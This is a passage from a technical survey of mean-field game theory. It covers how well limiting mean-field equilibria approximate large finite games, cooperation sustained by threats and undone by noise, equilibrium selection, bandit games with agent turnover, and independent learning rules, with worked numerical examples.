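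Auctions can also turn small differences in behaviour into large differences in outcomes. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) bounds exploitability in a class of auction games by restricting the strategies that agents use. Under these strategies, the gap between the finite and limiting games in how winning or losing an item affects agents' movements is at most proportional to the error in the population distribution.

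### Several types of agents

To derive their bounds, Yardim and colleagues also assume that all agents face the same payoffs and rules of movement. In *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, Cont and Hu (2025) allow every agent to be different. They divide the agents into groups, replace each group with identical agents who have typical characteristics, and solve the mean-field game between the groups. Each agent in the original game then uses her group's strategy.

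Their bound on the resulting exploitability has two parts. The first is a sampling error that depends on the size of each group. With finitely many states and actions, a group of n agents contributes an error of order 1/√n, weighted by how much the group affects payoffs and movements. If only the overall population matters, dividing N agents into m groups gives an error of at most order √(m/N), so four equal groups have about twice the error of one.

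A small group with a large influence is a greater problem. Suppose 100 large firms and 9,900 small ones share a market, and every firm's profit depends equally on the two groups. The large firms contribute an error of order 0.1, and adding a million small firms would not reduce it.

The second part of the bound measures how much the agents in a group differ from the typical agent who represents them, and it does not shrink as the population grows. Cont and Hu illustrate this with firms that make the same product at different costs. Smaller groups represent each firm's costs more accurately but increase the sampling error. Cont and Hu therefore choose the groups that minimise the sum of the two parts. In very large populations this is closely related to K-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar data points.

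The bound applies to the average exploitability across all agents, so a few may be able to gain much more. If the average is 0.01, up to a tenth of the agents could gain 0.1 each by deviating. *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (2026) contains a similar kind of result for agents whose influence on one another depends on their positions in a large network. In that result, all but a small share of the agents can gain at most ε.

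The constant in Cont and Hu's bound, which allows for different types of agents, must also grow exponentially with the length of the game in the worst case. This is because the six-state game satisfies the assumptions of their theorem, with all agents in one group.

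## Whether equilibria of large finite games approach the limiting one

The error bounds so far start from a mean-field strategy and limit how much an agent could gain by deviating from it in a finite game. But the exact equilibria of finite games need not approach a mean-field equilibrium as the number of agents grows. If agents can see every deviation, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation in games of any size, although the limiting game has no such equilibrium. Noisy observation removes these threats when there are enough agents. Even then, the limiting game may have several equilibria, and the equilibria of the finite games may approach only one of them.

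### Strategies that ignore the population

*Discrete Mean Field Games* (Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, 2019) models agents who move between finitely many states and choose among finitely many actions. An agent's cost and rates of moving depend on her state, her action and the population distribution. A mean-field equilibrium exists under the model's assumptions that costs vary continuously with the distribution and that rates change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution.

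Whether equilibria of finite games converge to a mean-field equilibrium depends on what agents respond to. A *local* strategy depends only on time and the agent's own state, while a *Markov* strategy may also depend on the current population distribution. Doncel and colleagues prove that every sequence of equilibria in local strategies has a subsequence that converges to a mean-field equilibrium. This also holds for approximate equilibria if the possible gain from deviating tends to zero.

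To see why, let V_N(π′, π) be the expected cost of an agent who uses π′ while the other N−1 use π. As N grows, this cost approaches its limiting value V(π′, π) uniformly over all pairs of local strategies. These strategies form a compact set, so some subsequence of the equilibrium strategies π_N converges to a strategy π. In each finite game,

V_N(π_N, π_N) ≤ V_N(π′, π_N) for every π′.

Because V is continuous, taking the limit of the inequality gives V(π, π) ≤ V(π′, π), which is the definition of a mean-field equilibrium.

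The argument fails for Markov strategies. One agent's deviation changes the population distribution by only 1/N, but if the common strategy is discontinuous at that distribution, the deviation may change everyone else's actions.

### Cooperation under threat

Doncel and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated game in which each agent cooperates or defects in each round. If a share m of agents cooperate, each cooperator earns 2m and each defector earns 1 + 2m. Everyone therefore earns 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. In the limiting game an agent cannot affect m, so she always gains 1 by defecting, and the only mean-field equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round.

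Now suppose that everyone cooperates until someone defects, and that everyone defects forever afterwards. In a large finite game, a defector earns almost 3 in one round and 1 in each later round. With a discount factor of γ, her average discounted payoff is about

3(1−γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ,

compared with 2 if she cooperates. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for every N if γ is at least 1/2. For γ = 0.95, a defector would average 1.1. In the limiting game nobody would notice her, and she would earn 3 in every round.

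Agents can also agree to defect for k rounds before they start cooperating, which gives an average payoff of 1 + γ^k. These equilibria are examples of the folk theorem, by which sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs through threats. The cooperative equilibria have no counterparts in the limiting game.

The mean-field strategy is still an exact equilibrium of every finite game, since nobody gains by cooperating when all others always defect. Its exploitability is therefore zero, even though agents could earn twice as much in another equilibrium.

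Punishment can also work when agents change their actions one at a time. In a second example, each agent gets chances to switch at rate 1, and all start by cooperating. After one agent defects, the others respond as their chances arrive, so the share of defectors after time t is about 1 − e^(−t). With a discount rate of r, each agent's total discounted cost is 1/r under cooperation, while a defector's is at least about 2/(r(1+r)). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in large games if r is below 1.

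A known end date would undo this equilibrium, because agents could not be punished after it, so cooperation would fail at the end and then at each earlier stage. Doncel and colleagues restore cooperation by adding a third action that is bad for everyone, but which forms an equilibrium of the one-shot game when everyone plays it. Agents can then threaten to finish in the worse of two equilibria, and it is in their own interest to carry out the threat.

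### How noise hides a deviation

These threats require agents to detect one defection among N actions. Economists studied this requirement long before the term "mean-field game" existed. Iijima and Oyama cite Edward Green's 1980 work on large markets as an early example of the result that, with many agents and imperfect observation, the only equilibria are repetitions of one-shot equilibria. Sabourian (1990), in *Anonymous Repeated Games with a Large Number of Players and Random Outcomes*, considered agents who see a random signal whose distribution depends on how many of them take each action. Under some further assumptions, play in any subgame perfect equilibrium (one in which every threat is credible) is an approximate equilibrium of the one-shot game.

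In the repeated game above, noise weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose, for example, that γ = 0.95 and that agents see only a public count of defections, which misrecords each action with probability 5%. They all switch to D if the count exceeds some limit. An agent who defects gains 1 now, and punishment lowers her payoff by at most 1 in each later round, or 19 in total after discounting. She is therefore deterred only if defecting raises the probability of punishment by at least 1/19, or about 5%.

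Her defection matters only if the count would otherwise be exactly at the limit. Each count has a probability of at most about 1.8/√N, so she raises the chance of punishment by at most about 1.6/√N. With more than about a thousand agents, this is below 5%, and no limit on the count can deter her.

In this example, the noise in the recorded share of defectors shrinks at the rate 1/√N, but one agent's effect on the share shrinks faster, at the rate 1/N. This fits the condition in *When Are Agents Negligible?* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1995), which shows that noisy observation reconciles finite and continuum models if the aggregate noise does not disappear too quickly as the number of agents grows. The paper's applications include durable-goods monopoly and corporate takeovers.

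Anonymity makes punishment harder because agents who see only totals cannot single out a defector. But identifying individuals does not necessarily make punishment effective. In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) study one large player who observes the action of each of many small players with noise. The small players still become negligible as their number grows if the large player's number of actions stays bounded. A government with ten possible policies cannot make its choice depend noticeably on each of a million taxpayers.

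Agents can sustain cooperation even if they meet strangers at random and see only their own meetings, because a victim of defection can defect in later meetings and so spread the punishment. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, such cooperation breaks down in large populations if some agents may be committed to defecting. Their result applies to symmetric, anonymous agents when a defector always earns more than a cooperator, as in the game above. It also requires the number of committed defectors to have a smooth distribution, for example because each agent is committed with the same small probability.

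If each agent independently has a 1% chance of being a committed defector, the chance that a thousand agents include none is about 0.004%. A rule that punishes any defection would almost always trigger punishment. A more tolerant rule would avoid this, but one more defector would rarely change whether punishment occurs.

### What newcomers inherit

Turnover shortens the time in which an agent can be punished for deviating. If agents in the repeated game do not discount but survive each round with probability γ, the condition γ ≥ 1/2 means they must stay for at least two rounds on average. Newcomers must also know whether anyone has defected, or they will not join in the punishment.

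If newcomers do know, they can keep up a convention even when nobody else ever changes her action. In Iijima and Oyama's model, agents choose once, on arrival, and leave at random. In their public-goods example, each agent's payoff per unit of time is the share of agents who contribute, minus c for contributors. An agent who ignored her effect on others would never contribute.

Suppose, however, that newcomers see exactly what everyone is doing and contribute only if all current agents do. A newcomer who contributes gets 1 − c for the rest of her life. If she doesn't, no later newcomer will contribute either. With a mean lifetime of 1, the share of contributors after time t is then about e^(−t), which gives her a discounted average of (1+r)/(2+r). Contributing is better if

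c < 1/(2+r),

and Iijima and Oyama show that under this condition the convention is an equilibrium for every sufficiently large N.

Turnover has a different effect here than in the repeated game. If agents leave at rate θ instead of 1, the same calculation gives the condition c < θ/(2θ+r). Faster turnover makes contributions easier to sustain because the newcomers who carry out the punishment arrive sooner. Without discounting, the condition is c < 1/2 at any rate of turnover, since faster turnover shortens a free rider's lifetime and the time contributions take to collapse in the same proportion.

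Noise also removes this convention. Iijima and Oyama assume that newcomers see a signal whose distribution changes at most in proportion to changes in the population. They prove that every equilibrium action in a large game is then nearly optimal for an agent who ignores her own influence. In particular, nobody contributes once N is large enough.

The assumption holds, for example, if each newcomer looks at k randomly chosen agents. Suppose that she free rides if she sees even one free rider among them. While free riders are rare, their number grows at a rate of about k − 1, so a single one needs about ln N/(k−1) mean lifetimes to bring down the convention. The probability that she is still there to suffer from it is roughly

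N^(−1/(k−1)).

For k = 5, this is 10% with 10,000 agents and 3% with a million. For k = 11, it is 40% and 25%. The threat disappears in the limit for every fixed k, but a convention could survive in quite large populations if newcomers observe carefully.

Under the same assumption, any sequence of finite equilibria has a subsequence along which the population's mean-field path converges to that of an equilibrium of the limiting game. If newcomers' beliefs also converge uniformly over all signals, then for any ε > 0 every equilibrium of a large enough finite game is an ε-equilibrium of the limiting game, and vice versa. For simplicity, the model assumes that newcomers interpret their signals using a fixed prior belief about the population, which may not match how earlier agents behaved.

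### Which equilibrium the finite games select

The limiting game may have several equilibria even without threats. Cecchin, Dai Pra and colleagues (2018), in *On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games*, give an example in which agents benefit from being in the same state as others, rather than losing from it as they do under congestion. Each agent is in state A or B and can switch at any rate a, which reduces its payoff by a²/2 per unit of time. Let m be the share of agents in A minus the share in B. At a fixed end date T, everyone in A receives m and everyone in B receives −m, so agents do better if they finish in the majority.

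If T is greater than 2, the limiting game has exactly three equilibria from any starting point. For T = 3 and a population that starts with 60% in A, their formulas give the following results:

| What happens in the limiting equilibrium | Final share in A | Value of the potential |
|---|---|---|
| The initial majority grows | 97% | −0.30 |
| The population ends almost evenly split | 48% | 0.00 |
| The majority moves to B | 4% | −0.20 |

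By contrast, each finite game has only one equilibrium when agents can see the whole population. Cecchin and colleagues prove that these equilibria converge to the limiting equilibrium in which the initial majority grows.

In the finite game, agents in the majority never choose to switch. They have no reason to leave the winning side just before the end, and the proof extends this property backwards to the start. Only agents in the minority switch, so the majority stays on the same side. In the limiting game, an agent in A may leave because she takes it as given that most others will leave too. If everyone expects this, most of them do leave.

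The selected equilibrium is also the global minimum of the potential, which here is the population's average switching cost minus the final value of m²/2. The other two equilibria satisfy only the first-order conditions for minimising it. A low potential does not always mean a low cost for agents. Cecchin and colleagues point to a related game, analysed by Delarue and Foguen Tchuendom, in which the finite equilibria do not approach the limiting equilibrium with the lowest cost per agent.

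Another way to identify the selected equilibrium is through the master equation, which describes an agent's expected cost as a function of time, her state and the population distribution. Over a long enough period, the equation for this game has no smooth solution, but it has several solutions with jumps. The finite games approach the entropy solution, which satisfies a criterion from the theory of shock waves and jumps only where the population is evenly split.

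When the starting split between A and B is uneven, agents' expected costs in the finite game differ from their limits by order 1/N, and an agent's path differs from its limiting version by order 1/√N on average. The constants in both bounds grow without bound as the starting split approaches even. In simulations where each agent starts in A or B with equal probability, the population moves to each side with probability 1/2, so the limit is random. Cecchin and colleagues did not prove this case.

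The finite equilibrium is unique because agents choose from a continuous range of switching rates with increasing marginal costs. Each agent then has exactly one best rate in every situation, and working backwards from the end determines the whole equilibrium. In the examples of Doncel and colleagues, agents choose from finitely many actions, so the finite game can have several equilibria.

Like the coin toss in the earlier two-road example, the two limiting equilibria that the finite games do not approach are still nearly optimal in large games, as long as agents do not react to the actual population.

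Noise can also select an equilibrium. Iijima and Oyama consider newcomers who choose between two actions, each of which becomes relatively more attractive as more agents take it. For example, entering a market might give a payoff of x, the share of agents who have entered, while staying out always gives c. If newcomers observe x exactly, there can be many equilibria, each with its own share above which they enter. If agents are patient and the noise is small, only one equilibrium remains in large populations. Everyone enters if c is below 1/2, and nobody enters if it is above 1/2.

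Suppose newcomers enter when they see a share above some critical value z. A newcomer who sees almost exactly z does not know whether the share will rise towards 1 or fall towards 0. Iijima and Oyama show that, when the noise is small, she assigns these two cases probabilities of about 1 − z and z. If she does not discount, the share of entrants when she leaves is equally likely to be anywhere between z and 1 if the share rises, and anywhere between 0 and z if it falls. Averaged over the two cases, the share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so her expected payoff from entering is 1/2. If c is not 1/2, she strictly prefers one action at z, so z cannot be the critical value.

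The population has to become large before the noise becomes small. If the noise vanishes while the population size N stays fixed, newcomers can again see the exact state, and several equilibria may return.

### Leaving out agents with extreme starting points

In a January 2026 proposal, *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, Djete and Touzi consider the opposite direction, from the limiting game to finite ones. They point out that existing results usually bound the average gain from deviating, so an agent with an unusual starting point might still gain a lot. They want a bound that holds for all agents at once, which is difficult if initial states, such as wealth, have no upper limit.

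Their weaker notion leaves out agents who start very far from the origin. A set of strategies is an (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium if no agent who starts within N^δ of the origin can gain more than ε by deviating. The radius grows with N, so the definition covers any given starting point once the population is large enough.

How fast the radius can grow depends on how sensitive agents' movements are to outliers. Djete and Touzi measure differences between populations by the Wasserstein distance of order p, which gives more weight to distant agents when p is larger. An agent who starts at distance N^δ adds about N^(δp)/N to the population's average p-th power of distance. This contribution vanishes as N grows if δ is below 1/p. For every such δ, they prove that the mean-field strategy is an (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium in large games. If agents' movements are insensitive to how far away outliers are,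 the result covers all agents.

With p = 1, δ = 0.5 and 10,000 agents, the definition covers everyone within a distance of 100. One agent at that distance changes the population average by about 0.01, whereas an agent at a distance of 10,000 would change it by 1.

In many cases the definition excludes no agents. Suppose agents' initial states are independent draws from a distribution with a finite q-th moment, where q is greater than p. Then for any δ between 1/q and 1/p, the expected number of agents outside the radius tends to zero as N grows.

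Djete and Touzi prove their result for games with one period and for a class of continuous-time games in which agents control their average movement but not its randomness. They do not give a rate. If the set of possible states is bounded, the new definition adds nothing to the usual one, so all three limiting equilibria of the two-state game also pass this test.

### Threats and selection among moving agents

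None of these convergence results covers Yang and colleagues' model of agents who move between locations. Those agents know more than their own state but much less than the whole population distribution, so their strategies fall between Doncel and colleagues' local and Markov strategies. Doncel and colleagues expect mean-field equilibria to be the only possible limits in many games with incomplete information, but they leave open which games these are.

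Drivers would find it difficult to carry out threats across a whole city, because each sees only her own neighbourhood and rarely meets the same people again if there are many locations. Within a neighbourhood, however, the others can see at once that a fourth driver has stayed where there should be three. If they remember this, they could try to punish her by staying longer than they otherwise would. This threat would not weaken as the city grows, because adding neighbourhoods does not make her harder to notice.

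Such punishment would be mild, since she can move away without penalty at her next decision and collect the switching payoff. Yang and colleagues exclude punishment from the limiting game by requiring strategies to depend only on the current resource level and number of agents. A convergence theorem would need to restrict strategies in the finite games in the same way, or allow memory in the limiting game.

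A compactness argument like that of Doncel and colleagues, if it worked, would show only that every sequence of finite equilibria has a subsequence that approaches some mean-field equilibrium. If there is only one mean-field equilibrium, as Yang and colleagues conjecture for two resource levels when crowding never helps, the whole sequence would converge to it. If there are several, different subsequences could approach different sets of thresholds. The rule that the initial majority wins would not determine which, because a stationary equilibrium has no starting date. The equilibrium a real population reached would depend on where it started and how its agents adjusted.

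## Agents who learn by trial and are then replaced

In the models so far, agents know how payoffs depend on the behaviour of others. Even the bidders who had to learn their own valuations knew how their rivals bid. If agents instead have to discover by trial which options are good, turnover steadies the population, because newcomers have no history. But it also keeps replacing agents who have found the good options with agents who have not.

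### Bandit games with turnover

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among several options without knowing their payoffs. Each choice reveals only the chosen option's payoff, so the agent has to divide its time between trying options and using the one that has done best so far. In a bandit game, the payoff also depends on how many others choose the same option. *Mean Field Analysis of Multi-Armed Bandit Games* (Gummadi, Johari and colleagues, 2016, first circulated in 2013) studies such games with many agents.

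Maghsudi and Hossain (2016), in *Distributed Cell Association for Energy Harvesting IoT Devices*, summarise the model. Each agent has a type, which determines how well the options suit her, and a state, which records her successes and failures with each option. With M options, the state is (w₁, l₁, …, w_M, l_M). Each round works as follows:

1. With probability 1−γ, a newcomer with a random type and no history replaces the agent.
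2. If the agent survives, a fixed policy selects an option on the basis of her state.
3. She succeeds with probability Q(f, θ), where f is the share of agents who choose the same option and θ is her type. She then adds the result to her record.

All agents use the same policy. One example is the upper confidence bound rule, which estimates how good each option could plausibly be and picks the option with the highest estimate. The estimate is more generous for options an agent has rarely tried, so she eventually tries them again.

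A steady state is a set of shares, one for each option, that produces histories that lead agents to choose the options in those same shares. It satisfies the consistency condition for a mean-field equilibrium but not necessarily the optimality condition, because the policy is given in advance. If agents choose uniformly at random regardless of their histories, the steady state is an equal split, even if one option never yields a reward.

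### When the population settles down

A steady state exists if Q varies continuously with the share f. Let S be the sensitivity of the payoff to crowding, meaning that a change of x in the share changes the probability of success by at most Sx. If

γ(1 + S) < 1,

there is only one steady state, and the population converges to it from any starting point.

This condition comes from comparing two populations at a distance D, measured as before by the sum of the absolute differences. The share of agents on any option differs by at most D/2 between them, so the probability of success differs by at most SD/2. A difference of p in this probability puts a fraction p of the agents in a different new state, which adds 2p to the distance. After everyone has played, the distance is therefore at most (1 + S)D. Turnover then multiplies it by γ, the damping effect described for the six-state game. Without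 turnover, this argument cannot establish a unique steady state, because 1 + S is never below 1.

The condition is restrictive because it requires the mean lifetime to be less than 1 + 1/S decisions. If an option always succeeds when nobody else uses it and never when everybody does, S is at least 1, so the mean lifetime must be less than two decisions. With a mean lifetime of 20 decisions, S must be below 0.053, so an option's success rate could fall by only about five percentage points if the whole population joined it.

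Maghsudi and Hossain apply the theorem to wireless devices that run on harvested energy and choose among small base stations. The devices at a station share its bandwidth, and a transmission succeeds if it is fast enough. With the parameter values of their simulations, their version of the condition requires γ to be at most about 0.50, or about two transmissions per lifetime, even for a device with the best possible channel. In a simulation with 1,000 devices and three stations, the total data rate was only slightly below that of a central planner with full knowledge of channel quality. The planner is a weak benchmark, however, because it assigns each device to the station where that device has the best channel, regardless of how many others it sends there.

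The theorem's condition is the same whether agents suffer from crowding or benefit from company, because S measures only the size of the effect. In numerical experiments, Gummadi and colleagues found that populations in which agents harm one another converge even when the condition fails. When agents benefit one another, the condition is closer to being necessary for convergence. Gummadi, Johari and Yu found in an earlier version of the work, *Mean field equilibria of multi armed bandit games* (2012), that congestion alone makes the steady state unique if the policy responds positively to rewards. With two options, this is because an option's reward falls as more agents use it, which leads fewer agents to choose it, so only one split of agents between the options can stay constant.

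A small example shows the difference. Suppose agents have learned what two options pay on average and choose the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−3d)),

where d is the amount by which it pays more than the second. If each option pays 1 minus the share of agents who use it, the only steady state is an even split. If each option instead pays the share of agents who use it, there are three steady states, with 7%, 50% and 93% of agents on the first option. The even split is unstable, and which of the other two the population reaches depends on where it starts.

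Gummadi and colleagues also show that, under their condition, the steady state approximates finite systems with many agents well. The earlier error recursion for games with turnover, with 1 + S as the largest factor by which the population map can increase distances, suggests that the approximation error shrinks as 1/√N. There are infinitely many possible histories, but turnover makes long ones so rare that the sampling error remains of order 1/√N.

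### Replacing turnover with a weaker response

If agents never leave, their counts of successes and failures grow forever, so the distribution of agents over states cannot settle. Agents also live forever in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Multi-Armed Bandit Game with Continuous Reward* (Wang and Jia, 2021), but the paper avoids this problem by having each agent's state record the rewards she has learned to expect, which stay within a fixed range. Rewards in this model can take any value in a range instead of only success or failure.

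Wang and Jia prove that a steady state exists. It is unique if rewards depend weakly enough on crowding and agents respond weakly enough to the rewards they have learned. Cautious responses therefore provide the damping that turnover provides in the earlier model. In the example above, where agents benefit from company, the even split would be the only steady state if the 3 in the formula were replaced with any number up to 2.

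### Learning to play an equilibrium

In both bandit models, agents may settle on a pattern in which many of them could do better. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and He, 2025) studies learning rules that lead to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The same N agents repeatedly play a one-shot game, without communication or turnover. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and change at most in proportion to changes in the distribution of agents over options.

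Their main assumption is that payoffs are monotone. Let F_a(μ) be the payoff of option a when the agents are distributed over the options according to μ. For any two distributions μ and μ′,

Σ (μ(a) − μ′(a)) (F_a(μ) − F_a(μ′)) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all options. Roughly, options that gain users lose value on average. This holds in any congestion game in which the payoff of an option depends only on its own users and never rises with their number. It also holds in some games without a potential. In one example with three options, users of the second lower the payoff of the first, while users of the first raise the payoff of the second.

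Suppose first that every agent receives a noisy report of what each option paid in the last round. She starts by choosing all options with equal probability. After round t she multiplies her current probabilities by 1 − τη_t, adds η_t times the reported payoffs, and moves to the nearest set of numbers that form a probability distribution. Here τ is a small positive constant and the step size is

η_t = 1/(τ(t+2)).

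Apart from the last adjustment, her probabilities are then close to the average of all payoffs reported so far, divided by τ. When τ is small, even a small difference in average payoffs makes her strongly prefer the better option.

The constant τ keeps the agents' strategies close together. Agents receive different noise and cannot communicate, so their probabilities drift apart. Multiplying by 1 − τη_t shrinks the gap between any two agents in every round, and Yardim and colleagues show that the mean-square gap falls in proportion to 1/t. However, τ also biases agents towards choosing all options equally often. In the limiting game, once the agents' probabilities have stopped changing, the payoffs of any two options in use differ by τ times the difference in their probabilities, so no agent can gain more than τ/4 by deviating.

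Agents usually see only the payoff of the option they chose, in which case they keep their choice probabilities fixed for a block of rounds. In each round, an agent explores with a small probability ε by picking an option at random, and otherwise chooses according to her current probabilities. At the end of the block, she updates these probabilities using the last payoff she found by exploring. Only a fraction ε of the population explores at any moment, so crowding is nearly the same as if nobody explored. Blocks slowly get longer, so an agent becomes less and less likely to finish one without exploring.

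### How much error remains

With reports on all options, the expected exploitability after T rounds is at most of order

1/(τ²√T) + 1/(τ√N) + τ.

The first term vanishes with experience. The second comes from random crowding in a finite population, and the third from the bias towards equal probabilities. Choosing τ = N^(−1/4) balances the last two and leaves an error of order N^(−1/4), however long the agents play. The error has the same order, up to logarithmic factors, when agents see only their own payoffs and explore with probability 1/√N, but learning takes longer.

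The table omits constants. The last two columns give how many rounds the part of the bound that shrinks with time takes to fall to the size of the remaining error.

| Number of agents | Exploitability of the mean-field strategy (1/√N) | Error that remains after learning (N^(−1/4)) | Rounds with reports on all options | Rounds with own payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
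| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

These guarantees are of no practical use to commuters who choose a route once a day. But they are upper bounds, and Yardim and colleagues leave open whether learners must do worse than the 1/√N error that agents achieve if they know the mean-field strategy. If payoffs are strongly monotone, meaning that the sum in the assumption is at most a negative multiple of the squared distance between the two distributions, the remaining error falls to order N^(−1/3). Both results require agents to know N, because the best τ depends on it.

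In experiments, agents learned faster than the bounds suggest. Yardim and colleagues tested artificial games with five options and between 20 and 1,000 agents, as well as a choice among three routes into Zurich, with travel times estimated from road sensors. Exploitability fell during learning and then fluctuated at a level that was lower in larger populations. They also had 100 simulated users choose every minute among five entry servers of Tor, a network for anonymous communication. These choices also settled down, but the delays depended mostly on Tor's other users, so the experiment hardly tested the game among the 100. A simple adaptation of online mirror descent, the method used for the Sioux Falls network, tended to diverge or cycle in the artificial games.

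### What forgetting costs

Yardim and colleagues remark that constant replacement by uninformed agents would leave exploitability of the order of the replacement rate, 1−γ, in their setting. They do not prove this, but simple arithmetic shows how such a loss arises. Suppose one of two options pays 0.3 less per decision than the other, and a newcomer needs ten decisions to find out which. Until then she chooses at random and loses 0.15 per decision on average. In a steady population, a fraction 1 − γ^10 of agents are still making their first ten decisions, so the average loss per decision is

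0.15(1 − γ^10),

or about 1.5(1−γ) if agents live long. The table compares this loss with the sensitivity to crowding that the uniqueness theorem for bandit games allows.

| Mean lifetime in decisions | Sensitivity S must be below | Agents still learning | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 89% | 0.134 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 40% | 0.060 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 5% | 0.007 |

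When crowding is substantial, the theorem guarantees a unique steady state only if lifetimes are so short that agents have almost no time to use what they learn. The experiments of Gummadi and colleagues indicate that congestion can stabilise the population without such rapid turnover, so agents in a congestion game may be able to live much longer than the theorem allows.

Uninformed newcomers can do as well as experienced drivers. If two roads are both worth using and newcomers pick one at random, experienced drivers can shift to the emptier road until both take equally long, so the newcomers lose no time by choosing at random. Newcomers do worse when they pick options that informed agents would avoid, or when there are so many newcomers that the other agents cannot offset their choices.

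The constant τ in the learning rule has a similar effect to turnover. Both draw agents back towards a common starting point, and both leave an error roughly proportional to how strongly they do so. But agents can use a smaller τ in a larger population, whereas the turnover rate need not fall as N grows. If that rate stays fixed, adding agents would not remove the loss from forgetting.

### Agents who revise their strategies

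Agents may also change strategy without leaving. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (Grassi, June 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Pisa, studies agents with two independent random clocks. When an agent's decision clock rings, she acts, collects a payoff that depends on what the others are doing, and moves to a new state. When her revision clock rings, she may switch to another policy. The probability of each switch depends on what the policies would earn if the population stayed as it is, so agents must know these values rather than learn them by trial. One application is a scheme in which people pay for shared resources with tokens, and an agent's state is her token balance.

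In the limit of infinitely many agents, the shares of agents in each state and with each policy follow a system of differential equations. Grassi uses a theorem by Thomas Kurtz to prove that a population of N agents stays close to the solution over any fixed period, with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. The proof requires that the switching rates change at most in proportion to changes in payoffs and in the population. In simulations, the error shrank in proportion to 1/√N.

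Grassi's long-run theorem concerns the movement of agents between states. If they all end up in a single set of states, the fraction of time they spend in each state converges to a unique stationary distribution. Kurtz's theorem does not extend to the long-run behavior of agents who revise their policies, and the limiting equations can be misleading about it.

The earlier example with two options and agents who like company illustrates the problem. Suppose each agent reconsiders at random times and then picks the first option with the probability given by the formula. If 60% of agents start there, the limiting share rises to 93% and stays there. A finite population follows this path at first, but random fluctuations eventually shift the majority to the other option. In the long run, each option holds the majority half the time, for every N. The waiting time for such a switch grows roughly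 like e^(0.115N). Ignoring constants, this is about 100,000 revisions per agent for N = 100 and 10^50 for N = 1,000, so in large populations the limiting equations are accurate for any period of practical interest.

Turnover can remove this discrepancy. Suppose newcomers who toss a coin replace agents at random times. If agents revise fewer than two times on average before they leave, the even split is the only steady state, and the long-run behaviour of large finite populations agrees with the limit. But agents then earn only 0.5 on average, compared with 0.87 when nobody leaves and most of them have settled on the same option.
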